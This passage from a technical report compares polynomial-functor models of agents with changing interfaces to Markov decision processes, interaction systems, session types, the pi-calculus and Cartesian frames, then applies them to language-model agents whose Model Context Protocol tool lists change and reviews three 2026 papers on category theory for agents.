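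*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* avoids the problem by judging every version of an agent by an external standard, its performance on user tasks. It assumes that changes to the agent don't affect which tasks arrive. The same standard therefore applies after every modification, but it is the users' standard, and the theory doesn't require the agent to share it.

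## Other ways to describe a changing interface

Decision theorists and computer scientists described changing interfaces long before polynomial trees, and one of their constructions is almost the same as a polynomial tree. We can compare the approaches by using each one to describe the same light sensor.

The sensor is on, off or destroyed. While it is on, a robot can measure the light or switch the sensor off. A measurement returns "dim" or "harsh", and harsh light destroys the sensor. While it is off, the robot can switch it on or wait. Once the sensor is destroyed, the robot can only wait. If positions are the robot's commands and directions are the sensor's replies, the robot's polynomial tree has the polynomial y² + y while the sensor is on, 2y while it is off, and y once it is destroyed.

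### Action sets that depend on the state

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a POMDP in which the agent sees the full state. Many definitions give it a separate action set A(s) for each state s:

- A(on) = {measure, switch off};
- A(off) = {switch on, wait};
- A(destroyed) = {wait}.

An agent with three states that allow two, two and one of its four actions has 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 possible policies that pick one action for each state. It would have 4³ = 64 if all four actions were always available.

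This MDP is a stochastic machine on a single polynomial, 2y² + y, whose positions are states and whose directions are actions, as in Smithe's definition of an agent. It handles chance better than a polynomial tree because the modeller can write the probability of damage directly into the transition.

Hidden states cause the same problem here as in a polynomial model. If the sensor can fail without any sign, the modeller has to keep "measure" available and let the measurement fail.

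The availability of actions can also be random. For example, a loose wire might make "measure" available on some steps and not on others. A modeller can add the current set of available actions to the state, which makes the action set a function of the state again. This makes the model larger, since four actions form 15 non-empty sets and each original state could split into 15 states. Smithe uses a similar method for random positions.

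Some reinforcement learning algorithms let the list of actions grow during training. A policy that stores a separate value for each action has no value for a new one. One solution is to represent actions as points in a shared space, where actions with similar effects lie close together. The policy picks a point, and the agent takes the nearest available action. If an engineer replaces the destroyed sensor with an infrared one, the robot can try "measure infrared" a few times, place it near "measure", and reuse what it has learned. Polynomials don't represent which actions are similar, because the directions at a position form a set with no further structure. But in these algorithms the new action still comes from outside, and the agent doesn't decide to acquire it.

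An agent can also gain larger actions without any change to its body. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* describes an "option" as a set of states where it may begin, a policy to follow, and a condition for stopping. The robot could have an option that begins when the sensor is off, switches it on, takes one reading and switches it off again. It would stop when the sensor is off again or destroyed. The paper treats the option in progress as part of the agent's memory, so the sensor still receives the same basic commands.

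### Translations between systems

The same paper examines when a modeller can replace a detailed system with a simpler one. It describes systems as coalgebras and separates two operations that earlier work often combined. A homomorphism merges states while keeping the interface fixed, and a natural transformation changes only the interface.

Suppose the real sensor is either cool or warm while it is on. Merging "cool" and "warm" into "on" is a homomorphism only if, for every action, a cool sensor and a warm sensor have the same probabilities of ending up on, off or destroyed. If a warm sensor burns out more often, the merger is not a homomorphism. When it is, the paper's theorems give conditions under which safety properties, value functions and measures of similarity between states carry over from one system to the other.

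The second operation could give the robot a simpler control panel with two actions, "look" and "rest". Their meaning depends on the state that the sensor shows:

| Sensor | "Look" becomes | "Rest" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| on | measure | switch off |
| off | switch on | wait |
| destroyed | wait | wait |

Another example is a policy, which closes a system by choosing an action for every observation. These transformations preserve homomorphisms, so a modeller who has simplified a system can change its interface without rechecking the simplification.

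Since natural transformations between polynomials are exactly maps of polynomials, both examples are maps that leave the positions unchanged. The paper's action sets don't vary with the state, so its version of the control panel is a map from 3y⁴ to 3y². There are 4⁶ = 4,096 maps between these polynomials that leave the positions unchanged, including many that translate "look" into "measure" after the sensor is destroyed. If we start from 2y² + y instead, there are only 4 × 4 × 1 = 16, and all of them use available actions.

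The paper doesn't give a full account of an agent with memory connected to an environment with memory. It leaves that to future work and suggests using wiring diagrams and lenses. Maps of polynomials are a kind of lens, so this report's earlier sections on wiring supply much of the missing account.

### Commands, responses and next states

Programmers face changing interfaces whenever a program deals with the outside world. Hancock and Setzer (2004), in *Interactive Programs and Weakly Final Coalgebras in Dependent Type Theory*, give the example of a printer, which accepts print commands only after the program has switched it on. In another of their examples, a program tries to open a network connection. If it succeeds, it can use a new channel, and if it fails, it can't. Their general interface has four parts:

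- a set S of states;
- a set C(s) of commands for each state s;
- a set R(s, c) of responses to each command c;
- a next state n(s, c, r) for each response r.

The sensor fits this format directly.

| State | Command | Response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | measure | dim | on |
| on | measure | harsh | destroyed |
| on | switch off | done | off |
| off | switch on | done | on |
| off | wait | tick | off |
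| destroyed | wait | tick | destroyed |

A client program chooses a command in each state and has a way to continue after every response. A server program receives each command and chooses a response. The same table therefore describes both the robot's program and a simulated sensor for testing it.

These four parts are exactly the data of a coalgebra for u ∘ u, the construction behind polynomial trees. The coalgebra's stages are the states, and the polynomial at stage s has the commands C(s) as positions and the responses R(s, c) as directions. After command c and response r, the next stage is n(s, c, r). The only added condition is that the sets of commands and responses belong to the universe U. Unfolding the coalgebra from a starting state therefore gives a polynomial tree.

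*Representing Continuous Functions between Greatest Fixed Points of Indexed Containers* (Hyvernat, 2019) gives nearly the same formula in a footnote. The structure is a function from I to Fam(Fam(I)), where I is the set of states and Fam(X) contains all families of elements of X. Fam takes the place of u. Hyvernat traces the idea to work by Kent Petersson and Dan Synek about thirty years earlier.

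The older theory also has several of the operations from earlier sections. Hyvernat defines the dual of an interface, in which a move is a choice of response to every possible command. In each state, this is the polynomial [p, y] that Smithe uses for controllers. While the sensor is on, p = y² + y and its dual is 2y², because there are two ways to answer "measure" and one way to answer "switch off". Taking the dual again gives 4y², so taking the dual twice doesn't always return the original interface.

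Another of Hyvernat's constructions turns a finite plan into a single command. Suppose the plan is to switch the sensor on, measure, and switch it off if the light is dim. The plan ends either with a dim reading and the sensor off, or with a harsh reading and the sensor destroyed. A program can check the plan in advance, because "switch on" always leads to a state in which "measure" is available. The resulting command resembles an option, with the added guarantee that every step will be possible when the robot reaches it.

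*Indexed Containers* (Altenkirch, Ghani and colleagues, 2014) developed the same structure to provide a standard form for a large class of data types. A typical example is the list whose length is part of its type, so that a program can't remove an item from an empty list. The length corresponds to the sensor's state, since it determines which operations make sense.

Maps between interfaces have precedents too. Videla (2024) works with programs between containers, the programmers' term for polynomials, and notes that Hancock and Setzer wrote programs within a container. But *Interaction Systems and Linear Logic, a different games semantics* (2009) already uses simulations, which translate one system's commands into another's and translate the responses back. When each system has only one state, a simulation amounts to a map between containers. Linear logic, which treats assumptions as resources,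 also has operations resembling the parallel product and the internal hom.

The older structures and polynomial trees can therefore describe the same changing interfaces. Spivak's main additions concern the connections between interfaces, especially the wirings in **OrgTr** that have their own states and learn from what passes through them.

### Session types

Spivak relates the login protocol to session types, an idea from Kohei Honda's work in 1993. A session type is a type for a communication channel. It specifies the order of the messages, what each may contain and who sends it. The type for the robot's end of the sensor's channel has three parts that refer to each other:

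- On: send "measure", then receive "dim" and continue as On, or receive "harsh" and continue as Destroyed; alternatively, send "switch off" and continue as Off.
- Off: send "switch on" and continue as On, or end the session.
- Destroyed: end the session.

The sensor's end has the dual type, with sending and receiving swapped. A compiler can compare each program with its type and reject one that sends "measure" while the sensor is off. The two sides don't have to alternate, so the sensor doesn't have to acknowledge "switch off" before the robot sends "switch on", but a polynomial tree requires a reply in every round, even if the reply is only a tick.

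Session types usually allow only one program to hold each end of a channel at a time. If two programs shared the robot's end, one could switch the sensor off while the other still treated it as on. A similar problem arises in **PolyTr** with two control panels that both change, because using one leaves the other out of date.

A session type describes the messages but not the process that produces them. For example, it doesn't include the probability that the light is harsh. It also gives the robot no way to recover if the sensor burns out before reporting "harsh", so the robot waits forever for a reply. Hancock and Setzer distinguish this hang, in which a response is possible but never arrives, from a command with an empty set of responses, which ends the program by design.

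### Channels that carry channels

The pi-calculus, which Robin Milner developed with Joachim Parrow and David Walker, goes further by letting the network grow. Its programs, called processes, communicate over named channels, and a message can be the name of another channel.

Suppose robot A can reach the sensor on channel s, while robot B shares only channel x with robot A. Robot A sends the name s on x. Robot B receives it and can now send "measure" on s, so it has a connection to the sensor that the original diagram lacked. Processes can also create new channels and processes. If the sensor is destroyed, a workshop could create a replacement with its own channel and send that channel's name to the robots. The old sensor becomes a process that does nothing, and any message to it waits forever.

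Polynomials can imitate the passing of channels if the number of systems is fixed. Let natural numbers stand for both channels and messages. Each system either sends a number on a channel or listens on one. A sender learns whether its message arrived, and a listener receives a number or nothing, so each system has the interface

p = ℕ²y² + ℕy^{ℕ+1}.

A single map p ⊗ p ⊗ p → y can deliver a message whenever one system sends on a channel where another listens. If several systems compete for the same channel, the map also needs a rule for which goes first.

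| Step | Robot A | Robot B | Sensor | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sends s on x | listens on x | listens on s | B receives s |
| 2 | listens on x | sends "measure" on s | listens on s | sensor receives "measure" |

The map never changes, but its infinite table contains every connection the three systems could make. The new link exists because robot B's state now includes the sensor's channel number.

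Creating the replacement sensor is harder, because this map connects exactly three systems. Spivak's trees allow an interface to divide, so a workshop's interface could change from p to p ⊗ p when it produces a sensor. The modeller would then have to supply a tree covering every possible division, and wirings for the results. A short program in the pi-calculus generates all these cases.

The drawback of the pi-calculus is that it gives less control over when messages can arrive. The basic calculus doesn't list the messages that a process will accept, and session types are one way to add such a list. Communications also happen one at a time, in an order that the calculus doesn't specify, while all parts of a parallel product move together. Even the pi-calculus can't produce a kind of sensor that nobody foresaw, because the replacement must come from a process that someone wrote.

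### Agents without a given boundary

All these formalisms start with separate systems. Researchers on embedded agency, the study of agents as parts of the world they act in, object that reality isn't divided this way. A robot is made of the same kind of matter as the room around it, and the laws of physics don't define a boundary between them. Strong light can heat the casing and disturb the robot's processor without passing through its sensor. A polynomial model includes this effect only if the modeller has listed it as an input. The objection is to assuming a boundary at all, so it also applies to models in which the boundary can change.

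Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames let us consider several boundaries at once. A frame starts from a set W of possible worlds, where a world is a whole course of events. It consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function A × E → W that gives the world resulting from each pair. A frame has no input or output ports and no built-in notion of time.

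Suppose a shutter covers the sensor. Light reaches the sensor only if the robot has switched it on and the shutter is open. Dim light then gives a reading and harsh light destroys the sensor. Otherwise the sensor is idle. If the agent is the robot alone, the frame is this matrix:

| Robot | Open, dim | Open, harsh | Shut, dim | Shut, harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | reading | destroyed | idle in dim light | idle in harsh light |
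| off | idle in dim light | idle in harsh light | idle in dim light | idle in harsh light |

An agent can ensure a property if every world in some row has it, and can prevent a property if no world in some row has it. It controls a property if it can do both. The robot can ensure that the sensor is idle by choosing "off", but it can't prevent the sensor from being idle, because the shutter may be shut. It therefore doesn't control this property.

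We can redraw the boundary to put the shutter inside the agent. The environment then has only two options, dim and harsh, and the agent has two distinct rows:

- exposed: reading, destroyed;
- idle: idle in dim light, idle in harsh light.

This larger agent does control whether the sensor is idle, although nothing in the world has changed.

Arrows between frames make such comparisons precise. An arrow from (A, E) to (B, F) translates the first agent's options forwards, from A to B, and the second environment's options backwards, from F to E. For any option a in A and f in F, translating a and pairing it with f must give the same world as translating f and pairing it with a. Setting the shutter to open gives an arrow from the robot's frame to the frame of the robot with its shutter. No arrow goes the other way, because the robot with its shutter can guarantee that the sensor is exposed and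 the robot alone can't.

Whether an agent in a frame can observe a property also depends on which options it has. It can if, for any two of its options, it has a third that follows one when the property holds and the other when it doesn't. The agent with the shutter can't observe whether the light is harsh, because it has no row that gives a reading in dim light and an idle sensor in harsh light. If it acquires a sturdy light meter that it can check first, it gains that row and its opposite, for a total of four. Losing the meter removes both rows. There is an arrow from the two-row frame to the four-row frame but none back, so the agent without the meter could act in place of the one with it, but not the reverse.

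Every polynomial p gives a Cartesian frame for one round of interaction. The agent's options are the positions of p, the environment's options are the maps from p to y, and the worlds are the pairs of a position and a direction. For the robot that can shut its eyes, p = y⁴ + y, and the frame is a matrix with two rows and four columns. The "open" row contains four different worlds, one for each image, and the "shut" row contains the same world four times. For longer interactions, the options become complete strategies, and the matrix no longer shows the order of events. Garrabrant recovers some of this order by moving the agent's early choices into the environment one at a time.

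### Regrouping the parts

Defenders of polynomials can reply that the boundaries in these models aren't final either, because wirings can be nested. A robot, a shutter and a light could have interfaces p₁, p₂ and p₃, joined by a map p₁ ⊗ p₂ ⊗ p₃ → y. If the robot is the agent and the shutter and light are its environment, the same map can be written as p₂ ⊗ p₃ → [p₁, y]. If the shutter is also part of the agent, it can be written as p₃ → [p₁ ⊗ p₂, y]. The same map can be rewritten in this way for all six divisions of the three parts into an agent and an environment.

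This reply works only if the new boundary runs between existing parts. If the modeller has described the robot as a single machine, treating its camera as part of the environment requires two new machines and a wiring that together reproduce the old behaviour. The original polynomial doesn't determine how to make this split, or whether it is possible with simpler parts. Regrouping parts also doesn't add any influence that the first model missed, such as heat that travels through the casing.

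Cartesian frames are more flexible here, since two frames on the same worlds needn't share any parts. But they don't determine the boundary either. The modeller still chooses the set of worlds and the options, and treats the agent as free to pick any option, which is not how physics describes a robot. The modeller can use frames to work out what follows from each choice of boundary, but needs another criterion to choose between them, such as which description better predicts the robot's behaviour.

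### Rules for composition

Polynomials therefore add little expressive power. State-dependent action sets already describe mode-dependence, and Hancock and Setzer's interfaces describe everything a polynomial tree can. New systems are easier to create in the pi-calculus, and Cartesian frames can redraw boundaries that a polynomial model assumes.

The stronger case for polynomials is that one kind of arrow, a map of polynomials, replaces many separate devices. These maps include the robot's two-button panel, its policy, the wiring between its parts, and what Niu and Spivak call a wrapper, which is a new interface around an existing system. They all combine by the same rule, and the grouping doesn't affect the result.

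For example, two of the light sensors have nine joint states. The modeller doesn't need to write nine new interfaces, because the parallel product computes them from the three already given. When one sensor is on and the other is off, the result is

(y² + y) ⊗ 2y = 2y² + 2y.

The robot has four pairs of commands, and the two that include a measurement can each return "dim" or "harsh".

Some of these rules have precedents in the work on interaction systems, so the advantage is partly convenience. It matters most in models with many parts, where checking every combination by hand would take too long. For a single agent that must handle chance or generalise to new actions, an ordinary decision process is usually simpler.

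## Software agents and their tools as a test case

Many software agents consist of a language model and a program around it, called the client. The model can't search the web or edit a file by itself, but it can write a request to use a tool, which the client sends to a program that does the work. An agent's tools can change while it runs. Such agents are a convenient test for polynomial models because engineers have already specified in writing the messages these programs exchange.

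### How a tool list changes

The Model Context Protocol (2025) is a standard for connecting agents to servers, the programs that provide tools. Under its specification, a session works as follows:

1. The server declares that it offers tools and whether it will announce changes to the list, a setting called "listChanged".
2. The client sends the request "tools/list" and receives descriptions of the available tools.
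3. To use a tool, the client sends the request "tools/call".
4. If the list changes, the server sends the client a notification.

The notification indicates only that something has changed, so the client has to send "tools/list" again to get the new list. The language model has no information about a new tool until the client passes on the tool's description. In the protocol version dated 28 July 2026, clients receive these notifications through a stream they subscribe to, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation for the programming language Ruby.

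Either side can fail to keep the list up to date. As GitLab's *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint* explains, a server that has declared the setting "should" send the notification, but doesn't have to. Clients may ignore it. In *MCP client update tools*, a user reports that the code editor Cursor received the notification but didn't request the new list. Another thread on Cursor's forum, *MCP*, describes a server that first offers only a login tool and adds the user's own tools afterwards. The user has to restart the session to see those tools if the client ignores notifications. In *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, Sørnes and Zubiaga made another editor, Zed, reload its tools automatically.

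### From an API to a polynomial

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. Smithe shows how to turn one into a polynomial, using a calculator with addition, multiplication, negation and a constant for every real number:

p = {+, ×}y² + {−}y + ℝ.

The positions of p are the operations, and the directions are the places for their arguments. Addition and multiplication take two arguments, negation takes one, and a constant takes none. Applying p to a set X gives all the expressions that use one operation or constant, with arguments from X. If X = {a, b}, these are four sums, four products, two negations and the constants. Applying p again gives nested expressions such as (a + b) × (−a).

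The calculator shows a number and accepts an expression, so its interface is ℝy^{p(X)}. Smithe points out that this is a monomial, because the calculator accepts the same expressions whatever number it shows. For a language with several types of output, Smithe suggests a sum with one term O_j y^{p_j(X_j)} for each type j. The accepted expressions can then depend on the type of the last output.

In the calculator polynomial p, a direction is a place for an argument. A more useful model for an agent that calls tools makes each complete call a position and each possible reply a direction, as in Spivak's login protocol. A tool with a set A of possible arguments and a set R of possible replies has the interface Ay^R, and the interface for a list of tools is the sum of these terms. An agent that uses the calculator has the interface p(ℝ)y^ℝ, since it sends an expression containing numbers and receives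 a number.

If the agent and the calculator are both Moore machines, the calculator's replies arrive one step late. When the agent sends "3 + 4", the calculator is still showing its previous answer, and it shows 7 only at the next step. Aberlé avoids this delay by running programs on Mealy machines, whose output depends on the current input as well as the state.

### A list that changes during a session

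Suppose a server first offers one tool, "open", which opens a folder and returns "plain" or "database". If the folder contains a database, the server replaces "open" with two tools, "query" and "close".

| Tools offered | Call | Reply | Tools offered next |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | plain | open |
| open | open | database | query, close |
| query, close | query | found or none | query, close |
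| query, close | close | done | open |

The agent's interface, written as a single polynomial with modes, is {open}y² + {query}y² + {close}y, or 2y² + y. An agent with two states has 2 × 2² + 2 = 10 possible entries for each state, so there are 100 such agents. If they all start in the same state, only two never call a tool that is missing from the current list. Both open folders until they find a database. One then sends queries forever, while the other closes the database and starts again.

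The interface, written as a polynomial tree, starts as y² and changes to y² + y after the reply "database". The tree excludes the other 98 agents.

In this example, the agent learns from the reply to a call that the list has changed. But a server can also change its list for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as an administrator removing a tool. A system in a polynomial model receives an input only in response to an output, so notice of such a change has to arrive with a reply. The modeller can mark every reply "same" or "changed", which turns y² into y⁴. After a reply marked "changed", the next polynomial has a single position, the request "tools/list", with one direction for every possible list. Each direction leads to the tree for that list.

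With ten foreseen tools, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible tool lists, so this polynomial is y^{1024}. A single polynomial with modes can also record the current list in its positions. Each tool appears on half the lists, so even if no tool takes arguments, the polynomial with modes needs 10 × 512 = 5,120 positions for calls.

The tree model assumes that the agent and the server always have the same list of tools. This is false for a client that ignores notifications, and it can be false for a client that follows the protocol if a call and a notification cross in transit. The agent may then call a tool that the server has removed. To represent such a call, the modeller has to keep the removed tool as a position, with an error message as its reply.

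### Tools that nobody foresaw

If the server adds an eleventh tool that the modeller didn't expect, none of the 1,024 directions represents the new list, because a polynomial tree contains only the futures the modeller included.

The modeller could instead use the set D of all possible tool descriptions. D is infinite but easy to define, because a description is a text that names a tool, explains its purpose and specifies the form of its arguments. "tools/list" then has a direction for every finite list of descriptions. If we assume that each description also specifies the replies, each list determines the next polynomial, and the resulting tree covers every describable tool.

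The drawback is that a program can check much less before the session starts. With the small tree, it can approve the plan "open a folder, and send a query if it contains a database", because "query" is always available after the reply "database". With the larger tree, no future list is certain to contain "query", so the plan has to include a check for the tool during the session and specify what to do if it is missing. Typed policies, which Smithe values because software can check them in advance, therefore lose much of their benefit.

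A modeller could also replace the tree with the monomial (D × Text)y^{Text}, where Text is the set of all texts. The agent can then send any text to any conceivable tool and receive any text in return. This interface never needs to change, but it allows every call, so the server has to reject the invalid ones.

Even a precise polynomial doesn't specify what a call does. A tool that searches for a file and a tool that deletes one can both take a file name and return text, so they can have the same interface, Text y^{Text}. The language model can tell them apart by their descriptions. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a person should always be able to refuse a call, and applications should make clear which tools the model can use.

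### Proofs about programs that call tools

Three papers from 2026 apply category theory to software of this kind. Such a paper can claim to find a structure in an agent, prove something about it, or make agents work better, and each claim needs different evidence.

Aberlé treats a map of polynomials from p to q as a program that provides the interface p by calling q. For example, suppose q takes the name of a city and returns its temperature in Fahrenheit, while p should return it in Celsius. The forward function passes the name to q, and the backward function converts the reply, so 68°F becomes 20°C.

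A map of this kind calls q exactly once. For programs that make more or fewer calls, Aberlé replaces q with a larger structure, Free q, whose elements are plans. A plan either returns an answer or makes a call to q and continues in a way that depends on the reply. A program that finds the warmer of two cities can make two calls, and a program that already has the answer can make none. Combining two programs means replacing every call in the first with the part of the second that carries it out.

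Aberlé's main theorems concern wiring diagrams whose boxes are programs. If every box has an implementation, so does the whole diagram, and the proofs about the boxes combine as described earlier. The proof assistant Agda has checked the framework and two small examples, a program that joins two lists and a machine that produces the Fibonacci numbers. The paper also covers programs that call several interfaces at once. Its rules prevent two parallel parts of a program from using the same interface at the same time, so the result can't depend on which call finishes first.

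The evidence for these claims is strong, but Aberlé doesn't test any agents. The framework could still help with unforeseen tools. One could treat the language model as another box with the interface Text y^{Text}, and write a client that gets a call from the model, compares it with the latest tool list and sends it only if the tool is listed. One could then prove before the session that the client will always make this comparison during it, though the proof would have to hold for every text the model might produce.

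Such a proof wouldn't show that the call was sensible or that the client's list was up to date. A proof about the result of the call would also have to assume that the tool meets its specification, which the client can't check if the tool runs on someone else's server.

### Polynomial functors on ordered actions

Wang (2026), in *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents*, uses "polynomial functor" in a different sense. Wang separates an agent's work into a planning phase, carried out by a language model, and an execution phase. To describe the planning phase, Wang breaks down the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, into 20 kinds of action, such as word embedding and layer normalisation. The objects of Wang's category are collections of labelled actions with an order of execution.

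Wang builds functors on this category from products, sums and exponents, but applies these operations to ordered collections of actions instead of sets, so the functors don't describe a system's outputs and the inputs it accepts after each one. On sets, the same operations give sums of powers of y. For example, the functor that sends X to (B × X)^A is the monomial B^A y^A.

The category also lacks some finite products, although the paper states that it has them all. Wang excludes any order containing four elements a, b, c and d in which a comes before b, c before d, and a before d, but no other two of the four are in order. The product of a sequence of two actions and a sequence of three would consist of six pairs, with one pair before another if neither of its members comes later than the corresponding member of the other. The pairs a = (1, 2), b = (1, 3), c = (2, 1) and d = (2, 2) form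 the excluded pattern, so these two sequences have no product in the category.

The paper's main contribution is naming structures, and some of its definitions need repair before proofs can rely on them. It has no experiments section, so it provides no evidence that the structures improve an agent.

### Genes, tools and tests

In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) makes all three kinds of claim. Banu models one capability of an agent as a polynomial in the usual sense. The polynomial's positions are the messages or actions the agent can produce, and its directions are the observations the agent can receive after each one. The agent's state can include its chat history. A gene has the same kind of interface, with proteins as positions and regulatory signals as directions.

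Banu's first proposition is that both interfaces have the form Σ y^{I_o}, where I_o is the set of inputs after output o. This is true by construction but weak, because every polynomial has this form, including the one for a coin jar. Banu says the proposition doesn't mean that genes and agents have similar mechanisms.

The paper compares acquiring a tool to the way bacteria pick up pieces of DNA called plasmids. Every tool comes with a list of the permissions it needs, and an agent can acquire the tool only if it already has all of them. An agent that may only read files can't acquire a tool that needs network access. This rule also works for unforeseen tools, as long as their lists are accurate.

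Banu describes acquiring a tool as extending the agent's positions and directions but doesn't calculate the new polynomial. A natural choice is p + t, where p is the old interface and t is the tool's. The obvious map from p to p + t leaves every old position unchanged, so an agent transferred along this map never calls the new tool, just as Smithe's meta-agent never uses a new output. To use the tool, the agent needs a new policy, which in practice it gets when the language model reads the tool's description.

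Several of Banu's theorems concern costs and errors:

- If every step costs at least 400 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) and an agent has a budget of 10,000 that never refills, it can take at most 25 steps.
- If an agent makes an error 10% of the time and a reviewer misses 10% of errors, an error gets through 1% of the time when the failures are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5%.
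- If three agents divide 18 tools equally, each has to rely on the others for 12. Without a shared directory, finding the right tool may mean checking 54 combinations of tool and agent.

These results follow from arithmetic and probability under stated assumptions. They would remain true if Banu had never mentioned polynomials.

The accompanying software has 1,813 tests and 116 examples. Banu also ran simulated trials with 100 random seeds. In one, a program damaged valid data in JSON, a common format for structured text, in one to three places. The software then tried to recover the data, either by strict parsing or by a series of more forgiving methods. Another trial compared retrying after an error with and without information about the error.

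| Trial | Simpler method | Banu's method |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering damaged data | 5.5% | 56.2% |
| Recovering damaged tool calls based on a public benchmark | 4.9% | 56.9% |
| Correcting malformed output by retrying | 68.0% | 99.6% |

The software also detected every simulated agent whose behaviour had been shifted to imitate an attack, with false alarms in 0.4% of cases. Banu warns that these trials show whether the components work as designed, not how often real agents fail. None of the trials measures the benefit of the rule for acquiring tools.

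Banu ran trials with real models, using Google's Gemini and the command-line versions of Claude and Codex. Guidance from the software raised the quality of work by 6.2% when several stages had to cooperate, but had no effect on single agents. This is some evidence that guidance improves performance, but the trials compared guided agents with unguided ones, so they don't show that polynomials were responsible.

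A further experiment compared ways of searching for better agent configurations. Suggestions from a language model reached a score of 0.49, compared with 0.44 for a method that made random changes and kept the better performers. When the search could also change the connections between stages, the language model's score fell to 0.36 and the random method's rose to 0.60. Banu concludes that the biological ideas are useful for organising code but not for optimising agents.
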